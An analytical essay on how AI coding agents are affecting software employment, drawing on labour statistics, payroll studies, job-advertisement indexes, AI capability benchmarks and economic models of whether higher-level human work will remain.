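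In the household survey, the number of quality assurance analysts and testers fell from 82,000 in 2024 to 72,000 in 2025. We might have expected firms to employ more testers if checking now takes up more of the work. But the occupation is small enough that the fall could be chance, and developers may be doing the extra checking themselves.

In its latest projections, reported in WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, the Bureau expects the number of developers to grow by 10.2 per cent between 2025 and 2035 and the number of programmers to fall by 7.3 per cent, continuing the current trends. The number of developers would then grow about as much in ten years as it did in the last three. The Bureau's earlier forecasts for programmers were sometimes far off.

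### Job advertisements

Advertisements for software jobs have fallen much further than employment. The job site Indeed publishes an index of them, with February 2020 set at 100. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), the index more than doubled in the 2022 boom, then fell to about 65 by February 2025. No other field had such a large boom and bust. The index had risen to 67 by early December 2025, and FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* shows it at 72 on 1 May 2026. Poleg's *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* finds that software was still much weaker than the overall job market in mid-August.

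The recovery began around the time agents became widely available. Advertisements for software jobs have risen by almost 15 per cent since Anthropic introduced Claude Code in late February 2025, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 7 per cent, according to Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed. Other occupations that suit AI have also recovered more than average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents quickly made developers unnecessary, although the recovery might have been stronger without agents.

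Senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the increase in job advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026. Advertisements for less senior roles also rose, contributing the other 29 per cent. Jobs with AI in the title, many of them senior, made up 37 per cent of the increase. Some of these jobs exist because firms are investing heavily in AI itself, and they could disappear if that investment slows. They don't show that cheaper code has increased demand for ordinary software.

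Job advertisements measure openings rather than the number of people employed. When few people leave, a firm has few posts to refill, so employment can rise while advertisements stay well below their 2020 level. Advertisements can also become a less reliable measure of hiring as AI makes them easier to produce. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs, with less intention of filling them.

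### Workers aged 22 to 25

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how well language models could do or assist with their tasks, and compared employment in these groups for people of different ages.

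They found no widespread loss of jobs overall. Since November 2022, employment has risen by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 per cent across the sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the more exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if their employment had grown as fast as in the other occupations, so the shortfall is about 19 per cent. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

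These figures cover many occupations, including customer service. For software alone, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024.

A fall of that size among young developers hardly affects the total number of developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 129,000 developers aged 20 to 24 in 2024, about 6 per cent of the profession. If there would otherwise have been a quarter more of them, about 32,000 jobs are missing. The household survey shows that the number of developers of all ages rose by 177,000 from 2024 to 2025, more than five times that loss.

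The gap comes from reduced hiring, not dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms are hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, while those already employed have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 programmers aged 22 to 25, with 25 of each age, and each year hires 25 people aged 22 to replace those who turn 26. If it starts hiring only 20, the group falls to 95 after one year, 90 after two and 80 after four, even though the firm dismisses nobody. As these smaller groups of hires get older, the firm also has fewer programmers in their late twenties. Raymond and Dillon's finding that Copilot reduced hiring but not total employment fits this pattern.

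The researchers also used Anthropic's data on whether people in each occupation mainly ask Claude to do tasks or to help with them. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude mainly did the tasks. Where people mostly used it for help, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 tended to gain. This is some evidence that AI replaces what beginners learn from textbooks more easily than what people learn on the job.

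Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it detected no fall in total employment. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, mentions UK research that also finds less hiring of young people in exposed jobs, beginning in 2022. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to a November 2026 report on the site Head Topics. Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests a general slowdown.

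### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

The layoffs in the news do not necessarily contradict the payroll data. Even if all 4,000 people Block laid off in February 2026 had been developers, they would have made up less than 0.2 per cent of the country's developers. At the firms in the ADP data, workers of all ages became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and colleagues that suggests higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs in California.

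A chief executive's explanation is weak evidence of why people lost their jobs. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made those employees unnecessary. Others may cut staff because they expect AI to do the work soon, before they know whether it can. If AI does the work of the people who were laid off, the firm should be able to deliver as much software as before without refilling their posts, but nobody can check that on the day the layoffs are announced.

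Firms may also cut jobs to pay for AI. People can lose their jobs this way even if AI does none of their work. In October 2026, Tech Times UK linked to a story about new job cuts at Amazon as the company planned to spend $220 billion on AI. The site also reported that Amazon wanted former employees back for AI jobs after its mass layoffs. A company can cut and hire at the same time, so its total headcount is a better guide to the net change in jobs than an announcement of either layoffs or hiring.

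Employers who are hiring often want people to direct AI. Sneha Puri, an economist at Indeed, says businesses still rely on developers to supervise automated coding, refine products and help clients adopt new technology. This is close to the higher-level work that Engelbart's followers would expect, but Puri doesn't say how many people do it.

### Other explanations

Many critics think AI gets too much of the blame for the weak job market. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the young workers' losses to interest rates. When borrowing costs more, firms tend to postpone projects that pay off slowly, including new software, and stop hiring for them.

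Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Young people's employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. The difference was still 17.8 points after they accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Interest rates may have started the downturn in software, but they don't seem to explain why young people in exposed occupations did so much worse than those in less exposed ones.

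Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told CIO Dive in late 2025 that overstaffing after the pandemic was partly why technology hiring was weak. Overhiring is probably the best explanation for most of the fall in software job advertisements, which had more than doubled during the boom and began to fall before ChatGPT appeared. It may also explain the losses among young workers, because people looking for their first job suffer most when firms stop hiring, and graduates enter occupations exposed to AI at about 22.

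If that were the whole explanation, the gap should not appear in jobs open to people without degrees, because workers in those jobs start younger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in those jobs, and among workers aged 18 to 21. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms, where much of the overhiring took place. The shortfall widened from 15 to 19 per cent between July 2025 and June 2026, after firms had had several years to shed surplus staff.

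**Tax rules.** From 2022, American firms had to deduct the cost of developing software over five years instead of immediately. Suppose a startup earned $1 million and spent it all on developers. Under the old rule, it had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed $189,000 in federal tax. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

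These dates fit both the fall in software job advertisements and part of the recovery, so the tax change may have mattered for developers. It can't explain much of the wider gap among young workers, which remains when the researchers exclude all computer occupations.

**Offshoring.** Firms that learned to manage remote staff during the pandemic may have found it easier to hire abroad. When the researchers adjusted for how much of each occupation's work people do from home, the gap narrowed from 17.9 to 15.2 points. This is only an indirect test, since many remote jobs stay in the country. If a firm moves 100 jobs from Ohio to India, American employment falls, but the total amount of software work doesn't.

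The most serious challenge to this finding is that occupations differ in their share of graduates. When the researchers adjust for this, the gap falls by about half, to 9.1 points. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it falls to 8.0 points, with a standard error of 5.7, so it could be due to chance. Young graduates may have struggled in the job market for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also harm graduates in particular because it is good at the kind of work they do, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect.

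The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP clients in the study are mostly larger firms, and the researchers included only firms that existed throughout the period, so a young programmer who joined a startup founded in 2024 would not appear. Some differences between AI-exposed and other occupations date from the pandemic, though they had largely disappeared by November 2022. The researchers present their findings as early warnings, not as proof that AI caused the losses.

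AI therefore probably didn't cause most of the fall in software hiring between 2022 and early 2025, when the tools were weaker and firms were cutting back after the boom. It is a more plausible cause of the growing gap among young workers since then, because agents spread during that period and the effects of the earlier shocks should have been fading.

### From jobs to hours

The employer survey counted 6.8 per cent more programmers and developers combined in May 2025 than in May 2022. None of these sources measures the total hours people spend making software, but for the total hours of programmers and developers to have fallen, the average person would have had to work at least 6.3 per cent less, or about two and a half hours less in a 40-hour week. Studies of programmers' hours show no such decline, so the total very probably rose.

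These three years mostly cover the use of autocomplete and chat assistants. The employer survey also responds slowly because each estimate combines answers collected over three years, so even a sharp fall in early 2025 would have had only a limited effect on the May figure. The payroll records and job advertisements run well into 2026 and show no collapse, but neither includes the hours of people who make software at new firms or in other jobs.

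A rise in total hours doesn't show that AI added work, either, since hours might have risen faster without it. Comparisons between firms isolate AI's effect better, but Chen and Stratton's estimates don't rule out a loss of more than a tenth of a firm's engineers. Even if AI had left every American firm with a tenth fewer programmers and developers in May 2025 than it would otherwise have had, a shortfall of almost 200,000 in total, the official count would still show growth since 2022.

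## Will there always be higher-level work left for people?

Programmers have kept their jobs partly because firms still need people to decide what software should do and judge whether it works as intended. Firms will need people for this only as long as AI does it badly or people refuse to leave it to AI. AI is already good at some of this work. Even if people always keep part of it, that part may be small or badly paid.

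### Is an agent just another compiler?

Osmani treats AI as one more layer in a series that runs from assembly language to Python. Compilers ended most hand-written machine code without ending programming, so perhaps agents will do the same. When a FORTRAN programmer in 1957 got wrong results, he looked for the mistake in his own statements without having to search the machine instructions.

He could do this because a programming language has rules that fix what each statement must do. Two compilers may turn a statement into different instructions, but the rules determine the result that both sets of instructions should produce. The makers of a compiler can therefore test it for everyone who uses it. Compilers have bugs, but when a program misbehaves, the fault is nearly always in the program.

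No such rules cover a request to "show the order total at checkout, leaving out refunded items". Suppose the request leaves three yes-or-no questions open, about delivery, tax and half-refunded items. Eight programs fit that request, and only the shop can say which one it wants. If an agent guesses each answer correctly nine times in ten, it gets all three right 73 per cent of the time. For a larger feature with 20 such questions, it gets them all right 12 per cent of the time.

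An agent may also write different code each time it gets the same request, which a compiler normally doesn't. This matters less than it seems, because a model that always produced identical code could still get partial refunds wrong every time.

Parnas allowed for an exception in which people specify what they want without describing a method. Agents have gone beyond it because they also accept requests that don't fully specify what is wanted. They work out a method, which extends what compilers do, and they settle the questions the request leaves open, which used to be the job of a programmer or customer.

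When a request leaves an agent almost nothing to decide, the agent can come close to being a compiler. In the rewrite of Bun, the old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests contained a million separate checks. Jarred Sumner also had agents look for faults in the new code. If something went wrong, he fixed the process that generated the code rather than the code itself, much as the FORTRAN programmer corrected his statement and reran the compiler. Willison quotes Sumner's report that Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026 and that "barely anyone noticed".

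### If agents become reliable checkers

Anthropic already leaves much of its checking to software. It uses automated tests, code reviews and security reviews, along with fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs to try to make it fail. Boris Cherny, whom Willison quotes, thinks code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by people.

A second agent can often check whether a program meets its specification by reading the code and the specification. To check whether the specification is what people want, the agent may also need to know, for example, how the accounts department treats a half-refunded item, and it has to ask someone if nobody has written this down.

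A second agent also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose one agent makes a serious mistake in one change in ten, and a second agent reviewing its work misses one in ten of those mistakes. If their failures are unrelated, only one change in 100 goes out with a serious mistake, but if both always overlook partial refunds, every mistake of that kind gets through. Willison and Alex Garcia used three different models when they audited Datasette, an open-source program, for security faults. For most faults, one person produced the test and the other produced the repair, so both had looked at the problem. The repairs took them almost a week.

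Suppose that, of the two hours the checkout change now takes, half an hour goes to describing it, an hour to checking the agent's code, and half an hour to trying the page with the accounts department. Reliable checkers would remove the hour of checking. The shop would then have to request twice as many changes to keep the same people busy. Much of what Vella and Blincoe call supervisory engineering work would disappear too, so the shift from writing code to supervising agents may be temporary.

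More software also needs more maintenance. The programmer James Shore, quoted by Willison, notes that a team that doubles its output must halve the cost of maintaining each piece, or its total maintenance cost will grow. This could keep people busy for years if agents write code faster than they learn to maintain it. But if agents become reliable at repairs as well, they will do the extra maintenance.

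### How far up has AI got?

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to each model's results to predict how its chance of success changes with task length.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and find that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for another year, the time horizon would grow tenfold, to almost seven weeks of full-time work.

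ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked, but the best models' horizons are now well beyond 30 minutes.

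Agents do worse on companies' own work than on METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on METR's results are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

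Real tasks have unclear goals and missing information, which probably explains much of this gap. But some tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of a company's tasks were impossible as written, even a perfect agent could not complete 80 per cent of them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI companies train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests.

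In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose which experiments to run, a skill that belongs to what Engelbart called the executive capability. They gave the models eight AI research problems. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran each experiment and reported the results, so the test measured the choice of experiments and not the coding. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem.

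Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

The models didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving, and they knew how the researchers would score their results. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the experts had known the rule, so the result doesn't show how models and people would compare if neither knew it. The best experts were also better than the models at judging whether an improvement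 was real. They first measured how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this may not be a limit specific to AI.

**Choosing research projects.** Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, address more directly the question of which problems are worth solving. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance, while another researcher would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time. But nobody carried out the projects to see which proposals were better, so the model may sometimes have been right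 when it disagreed.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, set the tasks and the standards for judging the solutions. A solution scores zero if it has a fault that a maintainer would refuse to accept. Other solutions get a percentage based on things like style and the quality of their tests.

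On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 per cent for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. The share of changes that maintainers would accept must be at least as high as these scores, because a rejected solution scores zero and an accepted one scores at most 100 per cent.

FrontierCode doesn't test whether a change was worth making, since a maintainer has already decided that, or whether users like the result. It also can't show whether the code will still be easy to work with in two years. Cognition says models struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated limits, and anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes. This is a notable admission from a company that sells a coding agent, Devin, although it also helps promote a new test.

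### The case that people stay necessary

Narayanan and Kapoor base their view that deciding and delivering will resist automation partly on how software engineers describe their own work. Willison (2026) quotes the three bottlenecks they found: deciding and specifying what to build, verifying and being accountable for what is delivered, and having the deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings that both require. Willison says that AI now helps him decide and verify, but that his value still depends on how well he understands the problems and their solutions.

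Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we already have enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some threshold. One of their examples is New York, which added a box to its layoff notices in March 2025 for employers to tick if AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. However, employers have little reason to volunteer that AI was involved. Evidence from 2025 also can't show what happens after a threshold that models hadn't reached by then.

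The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted by Willison, says some of this understanding came from changing a colleague's code. Before agents, a programmer who wanted to do this usually had to read the code and ask questions, and both people learned whether they still agreed about how the system worked. If agents make the change without that conversation, perhaps nobody will understand the whole system. A firm harmed by this has a good reason to keep people involved, but agents that can explain the code when asked might be enough.

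Laurie Voss argues that finding out what people want has to be done again for every piece of software, so it "becomes the whole job" as everything else takes less work. The argument doesn't depend on AI being bad at any of this.

Even if higher-level work remains for people, there may not be much of it. Suppose a feature takes eight hours, one of which is spent finding out what users want. If AI removes the other seven, the company has to make eight times as many features to need the same number of hours. Voss's prediction therefore depends on how much more software people will buy, which is still unsettled.

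Whether higher-level work remains for people also depends on people being the ones who find out what is needed. In *Software Engineering is dead (again)*, the programmer who writes as fffej describes emailing a colleague to ask for a case study to be put on the web. The colleague published the email itself as a downloadable file. fffej takes this to show why somebody has to ask awkward questions before building anything. But a human made this mistake, and an AI agent can ask questions too.

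The Roots of Progress' *As we may vibe*, an essay by a former software engineer and manager, predicts that whole teams of agents are about a year away. One agent would interview a client who had only a vague idea, another would draw designs for the client to comment on, and others would write and review the code. For now, the author still has to act as product manager and technical lead, relying on almost 20 years of experience. He considers memory the biggest limitation, because an agent starts each session without the understanding of him that a human assistant would have gained.

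If agents like these work, somebody at the shop will still have to answer their questions and try out the page, but the shop's accountant can do that. People would still have higher-level work, but most of it would go to those who use the software, and programmers could lose their jobs.

### Doing the work and answering for it

Narayanan and Kapoor list verifying and being accountable together, but these are different kinds of work. Verifying depends on ability, so better models will do more of it. Being accountable means a person can lose a job, a licence or a court case if the software does harm. A customer may want an accountable person even if an AI makes fewer mistakes.

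OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Some of that is probably work OpenAI's agents can't yet do well. But OpenAI also plans to keep people supervising the automated researcher it hopes to build by March 2028, even though that system could do much more alone.

The amount of work that AI can't do will shrink as models improve. People may also want a person to be accountable for some work, and how much depends on laws, contracts and customers' attitudes, which may change slowly or not at all. A hospital might insist for decades that a named engineer be accountable for its software, while a company that makes phone games may never have cared whether anyone was.

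However, accountability may not require many people. If an engineer must spend an hour reviewing each change, one person can approve 40 in a 40-hour week. If a five-minute look is enough, the same person can approve 480, but may be there mainly to take the blame. The number of jobs therefore depends on how much review the rules require.

Firms could take responsibility for software without employing anyone to inspect it. The company that sells an agent might promise to pay for any damage the agent causes and buy insurance against claims. This works for lost sales, but less well where money can't undo the harm or where the public wants a person to explain what happened.

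### If AI can do every necessary task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume that machines can do more complex tasks as technology advances. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and their wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, they can do every task and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation spreads faster than firms build up the machines and other capital that make the remaining workers productive.

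Engelbart expected something like the first case because he believed problems kept getting more complex. But harder problems keep programmers employed only if people remain better or cheaper than AI at solving them. AI's time horizon has been doubling every few months, and nobody has shown that the problems firms want solved are getting harder nearly as fast.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can do without. In his model, AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and it takes over all the bottleneck work as computing power grows. People may keep some supplementary work, but their wages fall towards zero as a share of total income.

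Programmers would lose the protection that a bottleneck gives them if AI could supply the effort at later stages as well as the code. We can't tell from Demirer and colleagues' estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25 whether it could.

Suppose people supply one unit of code and one unit of effort in the earlier formula, which weights the two equally. Output is 1, and it falls to zero if the people leave. If AI then supplies ten units of code and nine units of effort, while people still supply one unit of effort, output is 10. If the people leave, it falls only to about 9.4. Checking and deciding are still as necessary as before, but the firm hardly needs people to do them.

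These models describe what would happen if AI could do every necessary task, but they don't predict whether or when it will be able to. The assumption is a strong one for software, because AI would have to discover what customers want and be trusted with systems that can do harm. If people insist on human accountability, some necessary work by definition can't be automated, and Restrepo's result doesn't apply to that work.

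### Comparative advantage

A common reply, drawn from trade theory, is that people will still have work even if AI is better at everything. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than another worker would, even if the other worker is faster at both kinds of work.

Suppose AI can check 40 changes or interview four customers with an hour of computing, while a person can check one change or interview one customer in an hour. The AI is more productive at both, but each interview it does uses computing that could have checked ten changes, while each interview the person does takes only the time needed to check one. If a company has limited computing, it should have the person do the interviews, because each one frees enough computing to check ten more changes.

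This gives the person something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. If an hour of computing costs $100 and the shop can get an interview from the AI for $25, it won't pay a person more than $25 for an hour's work. If the price of computing falls to $4, the most it will pay is $1. The person still has a comparative advantage in interviews, but nobody could live on the pay. The maximum also falls to $1 if computing stays at $100 an hour but the AI can do 100 interviews an hour.

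In Restrepo's model too, wages end up tied to the cost of the computing that could replace a person. If many firms compete for scarce computing power, that cost may stay high, which would keep human work valuable. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. Someone whose advice cuts such a bill by a tenth saves $2,300 a day, more than most programmers earn in a day.

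Comparative advantage also doesn't imply that the remaining work will be in software. A former programmer might be worth more as a nurse or a teacher, which could be good for society but wouldn't preserve the profession. The argument also holds only if human help has no hidden drawbacks. If agents have to wait two days for somebody to finish an interview, or have to repair mistakes in the notes, the shop may not want the help even for free.

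### What would favour each side?

Employment figures alone won't settle this, because they wouldn't show why programmers kept their jobs. A better test would be to give the same vague requests to agents that can question the customer and to agents directed by an experienced programmer, then have the customers use the results for several months without knowing which was which. If the programmer's versions stayed clearly better through several generations of models, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If the difference disappeared and firms still employed people to direct agents, the reason would more likely be accountability or habit than ability.

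Pay would be another clue. If human judgement is the bottleneck, firms should compete for people who have it and pay them more as code gets cheaper. If AI is taking over the judgement as well, those people's pay should start to follow the price of computing, perhaps long before they lose their jobs.

Changes in how firms check software would also be evidence about whether human work will last. Spawn can let agents change its game without human review because a mistake in a game does little harm. If banks and hospitals let agents change their software this way, and their insurers and regulators allowed it, the case for lasting human work would be much weaker. That case would be much stronger if firms like Spawn started hiring reviewers again even though their agents had improved.
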